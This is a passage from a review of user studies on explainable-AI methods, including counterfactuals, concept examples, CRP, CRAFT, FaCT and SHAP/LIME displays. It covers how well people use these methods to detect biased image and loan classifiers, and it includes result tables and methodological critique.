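| Legs | Relevant | 86.0 | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour | Relevant | 48.8 | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Shape | Relevant | 74.4 | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | Irrelevant | 86.0 | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
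| Posture | Irrelevant | 72.1 | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All five | | 73.4 | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Before collecting data, Sixt and colleagues predicted that participants would do better with counterfactuals than with the grid, and worse with concepts. They were right about concepts (p < 0.001, large effect size, 0.78). The difference between counterfactuals and the grid was small and not significant (p = 0.44, effect size 0.09), which doesn't prove that the two are equally good. The grid's score differed by more than seven percentage points between the pre-study and the main study, twice the gap between the grid and the counterfactuals.

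Counterfactuals did help people find the colour bias. Of the 62 people who used them, 51 recognised it, compared with 42 of the 71 who used the grid (p = 0.033 after correction for multiple tests). Counterfactuals also helped with the legs. The published p-value is below 0.001, although a Fisher exact test on the same counts gives about 0.002 before correction and roughly 0.01 after it. People did significantly worse on the background with counterfactuals than with the grid (p = 0.033). The registered plan did not include these comparisons by attribute, so they are weaker evidence than the overall result.

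People who saw counterfactuals said "relevant" more often, whether or not it was true, which is part of the pattern. Averaged over the three relevant attributes, 91% of them said so, compared with 79% of the grid group. For the two irrelevant attributes, the figures were 25% and 17%. The gap between correct and mistaken "relevant" answers was therefore nearly the same, at 66 percentage points with counterfactuals and 62 with the grid. An auditor might still prefer counterfactuals, because a false alarm about the background only leads to one more test, whereas a colour bias that goes unnoticed may stay in the model.

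Random answers would have scored 50%, so the result for concepts is worse than it looks. People failed to learn from the display and also came away with wrong beliefs. Of 59 people, 48 thought the background mattered, and more than half thought the legs did not.

### What people wrote

Many participants expected a relevant attribute to hold in every picture. One participant in the grid group noticed that both animals could be blue and concluded that colour didn't matter, because otherwise "peeky/stretchy would be in one color". Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias, whichever display they had. Others thought in terms of likelihood. One participant who saw counterfactuals wrote that Peekies were more likely to be blue, though they weren't always, and that this might help the system decide.

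Exceptions in the grid probably explain much of the advantage of counterfactuals for colour. The grid contained red Peekies and blue Stretchies, which people took as evidence against a colour bias. In a counterfactual row, the same animal changed colour as the output changed, so people saw fewer exceptions.

The grid's "unsure" column confused 14 people because it showed the network as unsure about animals whose legs made the answer obvious. That may be one reason 10 of the 71 people with the grid rejected the legs, the attribute that defines the two animals.

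People who saw concepts struggled to tell which attribute a highlighted region stood for. Thirty-eight expected the display to highlight a relevant feature completely and every time. One wrote that if the legs had mattered, only the legs and the ends of the spine would have been highlighted, but every picture had at least the whole animal highlighted. Another noted that a highlighted animal could mean colour, shape or rotation, the same ambiguity as in a heatmap.

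It is unclear from the published comments why so many people thought the background mattered. The concepts came from a layer that divides the picture into a grid of only 8 by 8 cells, so highlights around the animal may well have extended into the background.

The reasons are clearer for the counterfactuals. Of the people who wrote about the background, 29 saw no change in it and called it irrelevant. Another 21 saw a change, but nine of them thought it too slight to matter. The other 12 decided that the background was relevant, and they account for nearly all of the 13 wrong answers.

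Those 12 people had seen a real but small change in the background. Sixt and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the attributes from a picture and used it to measure the changes along each row. On average, the background changed by 0.045, compared with 0.662 for the legs, 0.624 for shape and 0.440 for colour. Schüßler, one of the study's two lead authors, notes in a later thesis, *User-Centred Evaluations in Computer Vision*, that small changes are to be expected because every pixel slightly affects the network's output. The counterfactuals were faithful, but people had no way to judge how large a change had to be to be important.

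Later work on counterfactuals tries to avoid such side effects. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends that each counterfactual ideally change only one concept, and that people be able to notice the change. The rows in the Two4Two study, by contrast, changed legs, colour and shape together. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) set out what a good visual counterfactual needs, built an algorithm to meet those needs, and tested it on synthetic and real data.

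### Other concepts, and heatmaps

The experiment is strong evidence against one set of concepts shown in one way, but much weaker evidence about concepts in general. These five had little to do with the network's output, and people saw them without the output. Sixt and colleagues also designed the dataset to be hard for any method that highlights regions, by having an animal's colour and shape occupy the same pixels. A highlight could point out a cushion or a patch of snow, because these have their own pixels. The experiment also predates methods that join heatmaps to concept examples, such as CRP and CRAFT.

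No group saw an ordinary heatmap. Schüßler explains that the researchers left attributions out because they considered them unfaithful and because the attributes overlapped. Schüßler's thesis also includes an earlier experiment in which 64 people with a technical background predicted whether a network would recognise an object in a picture. Everyone saw example pictures with the network's answers, and half also saw heatmaps. People with heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time and the others 55.1% (p = 0.045), so adding heatmaps to the examples helped a little.

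Heatmaps can work better when the cue occupies a distinct part of the image. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment in which people learned to predict the answers of a biased classifier of huskies and wolves. With Grad-CAM, occlusion or SmoothGrad, they did significantly better than a baseline group. But when the task was understanding a network's mistakes on ImageNet photographs, no attribution method beat the baseline.

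Schüßler also describes an experiment by Mertes and colleagues that compared heatmaps with counterfactuals. The 118 participants predicted whether a model would find pneumonia in an X-ray, and they did significantly better with counterfactuals than with heatmaps from LIME or another attribution method. No group saw plain examples, so the experiment can't show whether counterfactuals would have beaten a grid of them.

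Sixt and colleagues did not test a combination of explanations either. A heatmap of the differences along a counterfactual row, as in *ECINN*, might have shown people that the background hardly changed. Concepts might have worked better in columns sorted by the network's output. The researchers estimate that comparing one new display with the grid would cost about £1,400, so such tests would be affordable.

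More information could also have made the displays harder to use. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) studied 24 people with varied expertise who used explanations to identify birds, and found that interactive displays gave them more control and led them to relevant information faster. Static heatmaps and concepts can overload people, and all 50 pictures in each Two4Two display were static. If participants could have changed an animal's colour and watched the output, they could have repeated the researchers' own test of what the network relied on.

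### From artificial animals to photographs

Sixt and colleagues argue that a method that fails on Two4Two would probably also fail on photographs with overlapping features, such as race and sex in pictures of faces. That is plausible for concepts, but it is less clear that the grid would do as well on photographs. Participants had five attributes to check, and the software had varied each of them across plain pictures of a single animal. A photograph of a street has far more things that a network might use, nobody supplies a list of them, and 50 examples may not be enough to separate them. The grid also suits a choice between two classes. With a thousand, an analyst would have to decide which to compare.

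There seems to be no independent replication of the experiment, and no later user study by another group with the same animals or grid. The 2021 version by Schuessler and colleagues is the closest to a repeat, but it used a longer grid of 30 rows and a different pair of biases. Its 30 participants rated how plausible various patterns were, and 83% found the legs convincing, compared with 43% for a colour bias and 47% for a rotation bias. The figures for legs and colour are close to those from the 2022 pre-study, so a subtle colour bias appears to be consistently hard to see in a grid.

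Schüßler regards *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) as a partial replication of the result for concepts. Its 125 participants predicted which of four labels a model would give a picture. They were right 63% to 65% of the time with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, compared with 60% with examples. They took about 12 seconds per picture with examples, but 46 seconds with 32 concepts. The pictures, the task and the kind of concept all differed from those in the Two4Two study. Concepts did not lower accuracy in this experiment, but people took longer with them and gained almost nothing over plain examples.

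## Heatmaps joined to concept examples in CRP, CRAFT and FaCT

CRP, CRAFT and FaCT give each concept its own heatmap and example pictures, to show which parts of an image a network uses and what it responds to there. The final versions of CRP and CRAFT appeared in 2023, each with a user study on a biased classifier. In both studies, people did better with the combination than with ordinary heatmaps. But a 2026 experiment with railway pictures found that people did not rate an AI lower when its concept examples all shared an irrelevant background.

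### CRP: one heatmap per concept

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that works backwards from the output. Suppose that a network's output for "wolf" is 10. LRP passes these 10 units of relevance from layer to layer until they reach the pixels. Along the way, each unit *j* of the network shares its relevance *R*_j among the units that fed into it:

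$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

Here *z*_ij is the amount that unit *i* contributed to unit *j*, and *z*_j is the total of all contributions to unit *j*. If two units contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 8, they receive relevances of 6 and 2. No relevance disappears, so the pixel scores add up to 10.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) restricts this process to chosen channels in a hidden layer. A channel is the grid of responses produced by one filter, and CRP treats each channel as a concept. Suppose three channels hold all the relevance for "wolf": 5 for a channel that responds to snow, 3 for fur and 2 for ears. To draw the heatmap for snow, CRP sets the relevance of the other two channels to zero and passes only the 5 back to the pixels. The scores in this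 heatmap add up to 5, so snow accounts for half of the output. Adding the three heatmaps gives the ordinary LRP heatmap.

An ordinary heatmap can therefore hide conflicting evidence, because concepts that count for and against a label cancel out where they overlap. In a picture of a remote control, several channels responded to the buttons. Those for round buttons counted towards "remote control", while one for keyboard keys counted against it.

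The heatmap for a channel still doesn't show what the channel responds to. Researchers usually find out by collecting the pictures that produce its strongest responses. CRP instead collects the pictures in which the channel was most relevant to the prediction. One channel responded strongly to thin lines on vans, for example, but the network mainly used it to recognise ships' ropes and electricity masts. CRP then masks each example so that only the relevant part stays visible.

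Achtibat and colleagues used these tools to find a bias in a widely used network. The ordinary heatmap for a picture of a safe highlighted a band across the middle, which contained a faint watermark. The examples for the most relevant channels in that band showed written characters. They then searched for other classes whose predictions relied on one of these channels and found "whistle", "mop", "screw" and "can opener", whose pictures often had similar watermarks. The same channel also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so deleting it would have removed a legitimate cue too. When they switched off the watermark channels, the network could still recognise the safe.

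A single layer can have 512 channels, far too many to show. In one such layer, switching off the 20 most relevant channels lowered the network's confidence by 95% on average, so a display of a few concepts can cover much of what matters to the prediction. But some channels have no obvious meaning. For a picture of a koala, several of the most relevant channels highlighted the face, and the researchers could not tell whether they responded to the fur or the eyes.

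### Did the black border matter?

For their user study, Achtibat and colleagues trained two networks. For the first, they added a thick black border only to pictures from 30 classes, so that the border became a clue to the label. For the second, they added it to every picture, so that it carried no information about the label. To check that the training had worked, they cropped the border out of the pictures used in the study. This lowered the first network's output by 31.2% on average and the second's by 0.3%.

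The 125 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each type of explanation was shown to 25 of them, and each person saw only one type, for seven pictures from each network. All the pictures had the border, and participants had to say whether it had affected each prediction.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
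| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

People with CRP did significantly better than those with any other method. There was no input-output baseline, but people without an explanation would probably have scored about 50%, since every picture had a border and half came from each network. People with Integrated Gradients scored barely above that, yet they were the most confident. Those with CRP found their explanations the least clear, perhaps because they had much more to take in.

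People were better at noticing the bias than at ruling it out. With CRP, they recognised 89.1% of the cases in which the border mattered and 72.6% of those in which it didn't. With Grad-CAM, they recognised 74.9% and 52.6%, so they wrongly reported a bias in almost half the cases in which the border didn't matter. False alarms occurred partly because LRP and Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted the border for the network that ignored it. SHAP instead understated the border's importance when it did matter, because it divided the border among many patches and hiding one of them made little difference to the network.

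Since CRP uses the same relevance scores as LRP, the rise from 56.6% to 80.9% must come from how CRP divides and presents them. But the CRP display added several things at once: heatmaps for the four most relevant concepts, masked examples and a short text label for each concept. A program suggested the labels, and the researchers, who knew about the border, refined them where they thought necessary. A label that mentioned a frame or an edge would almost have answered the question. Testing a group on CRP without labels would have shown how much they helped.

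The researchers also write that they chose 25 people per group so that the differences would be significant. If they chose this number after seeing the results, the p-values are too small. The lead of 17 percentage points over Grad-CAM is still large compared with each group's standard error of 3.4 points.

The question mentioned the border, so the study measured whether people could confirm a suspected bias. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge this and note that participants' technical training may have varied.

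### CRAFT: concepts from crops

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) treats a concept as a pattern of activations across channels, rather than assuming that each channel stands for one concept. It starts with pictures that the network assigns to a class, rightly or wrongly, because using only correctly classified pictures could hide a bias. It cuts crops from these pictures, runs them through the network and averages each channel's activations over the crop. It then finds the patterns with the kind of non-negative factorisation that TreeICE uses. The crops in which a pattern is strongest serve as examples of that concept. These crops contain only parts of real photographs, unlike ACE's segments, which have to be padded.

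If the examples for a concept look like a mixture, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest scores and factorises their activations again in an earlier layer. To test whether this makes concepts clearer, Fel and colleagues showed people five crops and asked which one did not belong. The 37 participants without expertise in machine learning found the intruder 61% of the time with the original concepts and 67% with the finer ones (p = 0.043). The 36 experts scored 70% and 75%, but this difference was not significant. Guessing would score 20%, so both groups could see what most of the examples had in common.

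To measure how much a concept matters, CRAFT multiplies the strength of every concept by a random number between 0 and 1, records the output *Y*, and repeats this many times. The importance of concept *i* is its total Sobol index:

$$S_i^T=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y\mid M_{\sim i})\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The *M* are the random multipliers, and *M*_∼i means all of them except the one for concept *i*. The top of the fraction is the average variation in the output when only concept *i* changes, and the bottom is the variation when everything changes. Suppose a network answers "wolf" only if there is both an animal and snow, so that its output is the product of the two multipliers. Each concept then has an index of 4/7, or about 0.57. If the output were the sum of the multipliers, each index would be 0.5. The indices for the product add up to more than 1 because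 the interaction counts towards both concepts. When there are more than two concepts, the indices don't show which ones interact.

CRAFT also shows where each concept appears in a new picture. It finds the mixture of concepts that best reproduces the picture's activations, then calculates how each concept's share would change if the pixels changed. Grad-CAM or another attribution method can turn this into a heatmap for each concept. In one example, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". The ordinary heatmap did not explain the mistake. CRAFT found two influential concepts, which the researchers describe as dirt and ski pants. Both are common in pictures of people with shovels, and the network had apparently mistaken the spacesuit for ski pants.

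### Huskies and wolves: heatmaps, concepts or both

Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT with a procedure from Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. In its husky and wolf task, which *Sparks of Explainability* also reports, the classifier relies on the background, such as snow or grass. Participants study five pictures with the classifier's answers and an explanation, then predict its answers for seven new pictures without an explanation, so they have to learn a rule that works on new pictures. They do this three times, making 21 predictions in total.

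Colin and colleagues included an input-output baseline. They showed another group heatmaps unrelated to the classifier, to check whether seeing any heatmap made people pay more attention. This group averaged 59%, slightly below the baseline.

| Shown while learning | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures and answers only | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% | 61.6% |
| ACE's concepts | 68.8% | 71.4% | 72.7% | 71.0% |
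| Grad-CAM heatmaps | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% | 82.5% |
| CRAFT's concepts | 82.4% | 87.0% | 85.1% | 84.8% |
| CRAFT's concepts with heatmaps | 90.6% | 97.3% | 95.5% | 94.5% |

Heatmaps alone and concepts alone each added more than 20 percentage points to the baseline, and the two together added 33. The combination scored about 10 points higher than CRAFT's concepts alone, or two more correct predictions out of 21. The combined gain was smaller than the sum of the two separate gains, probably because people learned the same thing from both displays, to look at the background.

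Concepts alone worked well here, whereas a plain grid of pictures beat them in the Two4Two experiment, where the cues overlapped.

Part of the gap may reflect different groups of people, because Fel and colleagues recruited new participants for CRAFT and ACE but took the baseline and heatmap results from Colin and colleagues. The comparison of CRAFT with and without heatmaps doesn't have this problem, but it involved only 32 and 22 people, and the paper reports no significance test. Adding the 22 people who saw ACE gives 76 participants, but the paper reports 84.

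The advantage also depended on the task. Fel and colleagues used two other classifiers, one for identifying leaves and one for telling kit foxes from red foxes. The fox classifier got half of the chosen pictures wrong.

| Shown while learning | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures and answers only | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| CRAFT's concepts | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT's concepts with heatmaps | 86.1% | 52.2% |

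Adding heatmaps to the concepts made almost no difference on the leaf task, and people did worse on the fox task with CRAFT than with no explanation. The combination helped most with the wolf classifier, whose bias was easy to see and filled a distinct part of the picture.

Participants did not have to say what the classifier relied on. Someone who gets 20 of 21 predictions right has probably noticed the background, but the study doesn't show how many people could have named it. The participants were online workers, and the results do not separate those with training in machine learning from the rest.

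### FaCT: concepts inside the network

CRP and CRAFT analyse a network after it has been trained, and their heatmaps and importance scores can misrepresent what the network computed. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by building the concepts into the network. It inserts a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations at each position of a layer as a mixture of a few concepts from a list of 8,192 or 16,384. The later layers receive only this mixture, so they can't use anything the concepts leave out.

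The rest of the network consists of B-cos layers. For any one picture, their combined effect equals a single weighted sum, with weights that depend on the picture. The output for a class is therefore exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, and a concept's strength is exactly the sum of the pixels' contributions. In one picture of a school bus, the colour yellow supplied 4.3% of the output for "school bus". Removing the yellow would not necessarily lower the output by 4.3%, because changing the picture can also change the weights.

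FaCT uses the same list of concepts for all classes, which makes it easier to trace why a network confuses one class with another. When a network labelled a basketball picture "volleyball", concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both labels. CRAFT finds concepts separately for each class, so it would list a similar concept twice without linking the two.

On ImageNet, FaCT's accuracy was less than three percentage points below that of the same networks without the added concepts. FaCT explains only networks built with these concepts, which is a greater drawback for anyone looking for bias, because an auditor could not use it on an ordinary network that a company already runs.

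### The same examples with and without highlights

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested whether highlights make concept examples easier to understand. They randomly drew 100 concepts from an early layer of the network and 100 from a late one. For each concept, they took the ten pictures in which it was strongest and made two displays, one with the pictures alone and one with each picture's attribution as well.

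The 38 volunteers who completed the survey belonged to ten groups. Each group rated 46 displays, some from each version, and nobody saw the same concept twice. This counterbalancing kept a lenient group from favouring one version throughout. Participants rated how interpretable and consistent each concept was, from 1 to 5. The instructions warned that highlights can also count against a concept. In a sample display, black at first seemed to be the common theme, but the highlights covered only some of the black areas.

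On average, the attributions raised the ratings by about half a point for early-layer concepts and by less for late-layer ones. This is probably because early layers tend to respond to simple patterns such as curves, which, without attributions, are harder to pick out from ten whole photographs than a late-layer concept such as a helmet. One of the largest increases, three points, was for an early-layer concept that represented the background, where biases often lie.

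The size of the average gain is uncertain. The published plot for this comparison includes only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without attributions. With 38 people in ten groups, only about four people rated each display, so some of those low scores were probably due to chance. A second set of raters would tend to score such concepts higher even if the attributions made no difference. If the half-point gain was calculated from only these concepts, it overstates the benefit.

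A high rating also doesn't mean that the person understood the concept correctly. Two people could both rate a concept 5 even if one thought it meant "snow" and the other "white". Parchami-Araghi and colleagues did not ask participants to name the concepts, and their study did not include a biased network.

### Heatmaps of faces from fair and biased models

Some biases don't correspond to a separate region of a picture that a heatmap could highlight. In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind xAiTrees, studied such a case with face-recognition models. They trained a fair model on a balanced set of artificial faces, and two biased models on pictures in which all the faces of one skin tone, light for one model and dark for the other, looked straight ahead. A model trained this way may do worse on faces with that skin tone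 when they are turned to the side.

Forty people each made 32 comparisons between LRP heatmaps from different models. When the fair model was compared with the one with only frontal dark-skinned faces, people chose the fair model 52.8% of the time, close to chance (p = 0.36). When it was compared with the model with only frontal light-skinned faces, they chose the biased model 58.1% of the time (p = 0.005). Their confidence did not reliably follow the models' fairness.

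The p-values are consistent with about 300 choices per pairing, which suggests that the test treated every choice as independent. Choices by the same person are often alike, so p = 0.005 may overstate the evidence that people preferred the biased model, though they could not pick out the fair model either way.

A heatmap of a face can highlight the eyes or the nose, but it can't show that side views of some faces were missing from the training pictures. Concept examples might have hinted at this, for instance if the examples for a side view had all shown faces with one skin tone. No group saw such examples, so the study shows this weakness of heatmaps but not whether concepts would fix it.

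### What stays the same in the railway pictures

Concept examples help only if the reader draws the right conclusion from them. The reader has to look for what the examples share, because that is what the model uses. If five pictures show people at different distances from a railway track but always in front of the same building, the model is probably responding to the building. The reader also has to realise that the building shouldn't be used to judge whether someone is in danger.

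Even the first step can go wrong if the pictures come from a narrow collection. When Achtibat and colleagues drew examples only from a set of bird photographs, the birds often belonged to the same species and shared many features. Adding pictures from ImageNet made it easier to see that one channel stood for dots and another for a red spot.

*When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) tested how people judge such examples. The 59 participants came from a university participant pool. In each of 128 trials, they saw a picture of a person near a railway track and an AI's classification of it, "dangerous" or "not dangerous", and said whether they agreed. They then saw five concept images and rated how well the AI had done its job, from 0 to 100.

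The AI was simulated, so the researchers could decide what the concept images had in common. Three features were relevant to danger: the person's distance from the track, the direction they faced, and what they were doing. The background was irrelevant. Each feature either matched the original picture in all five concept images or varied among them. A sensible judge would give higher ratings when the relevant features stayed the same and lower ratings when the background stayed the same.

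| Feature | Rating when it stayed the same | Rating when it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants rated the AI higher for keeping each of the relevant features, but they did not rate it lower for keeping the background. Ratings were in fact slightly higher when the background stayed the same, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.10). For 40 of the 59 participants, the background changed their average rating by less than five points. Of the rest, 14 gave higher ratings when the background stayed the same and five when it varied.

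When the distance varied, people gave significantly higher ratings if the background stayed the same (p = 0.010). This combination is the worst case, because such an AI ignores how close the person is to the track and responds to the background instead. Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have wanted the AI to get at least something right. They also suggest that people may have answered an easier question, whether a feature matters for danger, and ignored the background because it doesn't.

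These results are more troubling because an introductory video had warned participants that concept images can be too similar to the original and that an AI with such concepts may fail in new situations. The repetition was also easy to see, since the background was either identical in all five images or visibly different. A real model might respond to something harder to notice, such as sunny weather or rural scenery.

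The rating doesn't show where people's reasoning failed. Some may not have noticed the repeated background, while others may have noticed it and thought it harmless. Asking them what the AI had used would have distinguished these two groups. The study also can't show whether concept images were better or worse than no explanation, because every participant saw them.

Müller and Klausing point out that earlier studies used biases that a small patch of a picture can show on its own. In the CRP study, people saw the relevant parts of each example with the rest hidden. The railway images showed whole scenes without highlights, so people had to compare five pictures and work out which of several features the AI had used. Masks that left the building visible and hid the person would have made the bias much easier to see, but people would still have had to decide that the bias was a fault.

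## Biased models of tabular data shown to lay people in different displays

Columns in a table have names, so people don't first have to recognise what a feature is, as they do with a highlighted region of a picture. If a loan model uses a column called "sex", any display that lists the columns shows lay readers at once that the model has this information. They still have to work out whether it changes the decision, by how much, and whom it disadvantages.

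In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed people a biased loan model through displays from five widely used tools. People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, apparently because they thought it was more biased. But the study mostly measured whether people suspected a bias, and their suspicions fell only modestly when the researchers replaced the model with a fairer one.

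### One applicant in six displays

The tools were SHAP, LIME, Anchors, ELI5 (which lists each feature's contribution in a table) and Ceteris-Paribus ("other things being equal") Profiles. SHAP has two layouts, so there were six displays.

In an invented example, a model approves loans for applicants who score 0.50 or above, and the average score is 0.30. A 45-year-old woman with a degree who works 40 hours a week in sales scores 0.40. Her feature attributions are +0.20 for education, +0.10 for age, +0.05 for occupation, −0.05 for hours and −0.20 for sex. If she were a man, her score would be 0.65.

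| Display | What the woman would see |
|---|---|
| SHAP waterfall plot | Arrows that lead step by step from 0.30 to 0.40, including one for sex that goes back by 0.20 |
| SHAP force plot | The same scores in a single bar, with red sections for increases and blue ones for decreases |
| ELI5 | A table of scores, from dark green for the largest increase to dark red for the largest decrease |
| LIME | The chances of approval and refusal, a bar for each feature pointing left or right, and a coloured table of her details |
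| Ceteris-Paribus Profiles | A small chart for each feature, such as a curve for age and two bars for sex: 0.40 for a woman and 0.65 for a man |
| Anchors | A rule such as "female, 40 hours or fewer: refused in 95% of cases", with examples that fit it and examples that don't |

Only the profiles show directly that she would have got the loan as a man. The score of −0.20 suggests it, but readers can't tell from a score what the output would be if that feature alone changed. The anchor reveals the bias only if sex is one of its conditions.

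Kaufman and colleagues used the same feature order and contribution values in every display, so that differences in the results would come from the display's design. Their results for LIME therefore concern its layout, not how faithfully its surrogate approximates a model.

### The loan model and its readers

The researchers trained a LightGBM model, which combines many decision trees, on census records of 48,842 people. It used five features: age, education, occupation, weekly hours and sex. Because the census recorded incomes but not loans, they derived the loan decisions from the income predictions. By their definition, 31% of the men and 11% of the women in the data received a loan. The model widened this gap, approving 24% of men and 1.4% of women in the test data.

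Each participant used one display and saw seven scenarios. Three were about men and three about women. The last showed a man and a woman who differed only in sex, and only one of them got the loan.

This part of the study had 438 participants, about 73 for each display. Of the 818 people in the whole project, about three-quarters said they were beginners in machine learning or knew nothing about it, and 22 called themselves experts.

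To measure comprehension, the researchers asked whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power, and which features pushed the model towards "yes" or "no". To measure trust, they asked for ratings of statements such as "This model is accurate." They measured perceived bias with four yes-or-no questions: whether the model included potentially discriminating factors, whether it used all the features it should, whether it avoided unnecessary ones, and whether it was fair. The table gives average totals over all scenarios.

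| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-Paribus Profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The order for trust is the reverse of the order for perceived bias. The two SHAP plots contain the same numbers, and people understood them about equally well, but people perceived more bias and had less trust with the force plot. Layout alone may therefore make a difference.

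The profiles had the lowest score for perceived bias, although they contain the clearest evidence of bias. Readers may have missed the two bars for sex among the other charts. The profiles' low comprehension score is partly due to the questions, which asked about the size and direction of each feature's influence. The attribution displays show both directly, but readers of the profiles have to estimate them from the shapes of the charts. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that the designers of the profiles did not set out to show feature importance.

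Across participants, comprehension and trust had a correlation of −0.28, so differences in comprehension account for only about 8% of the variation in trust. The researchers fitted a mediation model to estimate how much of this link perceived bias explained. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Someone who scored 10 points higher on comprehension would therefore report about 6.3 fewer points of trust. Apart from this indirect effect, comprehension had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.49).

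People answered all these questions together, so the figures cannot show which opinion came first. Someone who disliked the model for any reason might call it both unfair and inaccurate, which would raise perceived bias and lower trust.

### Seeing a bias or only suspecting one

Participants could easily agree that a model includes "potentially discriminating factors" when the display listed sex and age. The other questions about bias were even less specific. A participant who thought a loan model should also consider debts would deny that it used all the features it should, and the researchers counted that answer as perceived bias. None of the four questions asked which feature was at fault or whether the model favoured men or women. A participant could therefore score high on perceived bias after noticing that being a woman lowered the estimate, or just from disliking the list of features.

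Even people who found the bias may not have needed the display. Every group saw the man and the woman who differed only in sex and got different decisions, which is enough to reveal the bias without any explanation. The study had no baseline group that saw only the model's inputs and outputs, so it can't show how many people would have found the bias that way.

Three follow-up experiments, with 380 new participants, provide better evidence. The figures below are effect sizes, meaning the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. An effect of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

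| What changed | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers added to the Ceteris-Paribus Profiles | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Fairer model in the same display | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| More complex display of the same biased model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

Only the experiment with the fairer model tests whether people's suspicions of bias match the models' actual bias. The researchers trained a second model whose approval rates had to be nearly equal for men and women and for older and younger people. This lowered accuracy only from 81.4% to 79.0%. They showed both models in a display that combined parts of LIME's layout with SHAP's force plot.

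People perceived slightly less bias in the fairer model. If the scores followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.33 would mean that a random viewer of the biased model reported more bias than a random viewer of the fairer one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if people could not tell the models apart. Some participants called the fairer model discriminatory because its features included sex and age. They may have been right, since a model can approve equal shares of men and women and still use sex, for example by giving women extra points to offset a rule about working hours.

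Participants' own prospects mattered more than any of these changes. People trusted the model more when they expected it to give them a loan, or when they expected a refusal and thought that was right. The effect size was 1.26 for trust and −0.98 for perceived bias. The people a model favours may therefore be the least likely to report in an audit that it is biased.

### Adding information to a display

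In the experiment with the profiles, participants could move the mouse over a chart to see the model's output and the size and direction of each feature's influence. The display was therefore a hybrid explanation that combined an attribution with charts of what would happen if the applicant's details changed. Comprehension rose the most, unsurprisingly, since the new numbers were direct answers to the comprehension questions. Perceived bias also rose and trust fell, so the numbers seem to have made the bias easier to notice.

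In the last experiment, however, the group with more evidence of the model's bias available perceived less bias and trusted the model more. Both groups saw the same biased model with attribution scores, but this group could also bring up a Ceteris-Paribus Profile for each feature, while the other had a simplified display without axes. Because the displays differed in more than one way, the experiment can't show whether the profiles were responsible.

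The published p-values make the smaller effects look more certain than they are. Kaufman and colleagues report p < 0.001 for an effect of 0.20 on trust, but with about 75 people in each group, a difference of that size between people would normally give a p-value of about 0.2. The tests probably treated every answer as independent. This problem matters less for the fairer model's results because the effects are larger.

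### Reading more into a display than it shows

A reader can understand everything in a display and still draw a conclusion it does not support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this on 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning.

The researchers used a decision tree for about half of the participants and logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, for the rest. Both models are simple enough to explain exactly, so an unfaithful explanation could not have caused misreadings. The models predicted a patient's risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI).

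Each participant saw four kinds of explanation, each for a different patient and disease. One was a chart of how important each feature was overall. Another was a decision surface, a map of how the prediction changes as two features vary and the rest stay fixed. The others were a counterfactual and the model itself, as a tree or an equation. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation settled one of the statements but not the other. These are examples of unsettled statements from the decision-tree version:

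| Explanation | A statement it does not settle | Correct on the settled statement | Correct on the unsettled statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | Raising BMI and age raises the risk | 68% | About 20% |
| Decision surface | BMI and glucose are the most influential features | 85% | About 24% |
| Counterfactual | BMI and glucose are the most influential features | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | Blood pressure has the most impact on this result | 50% | About 27% |

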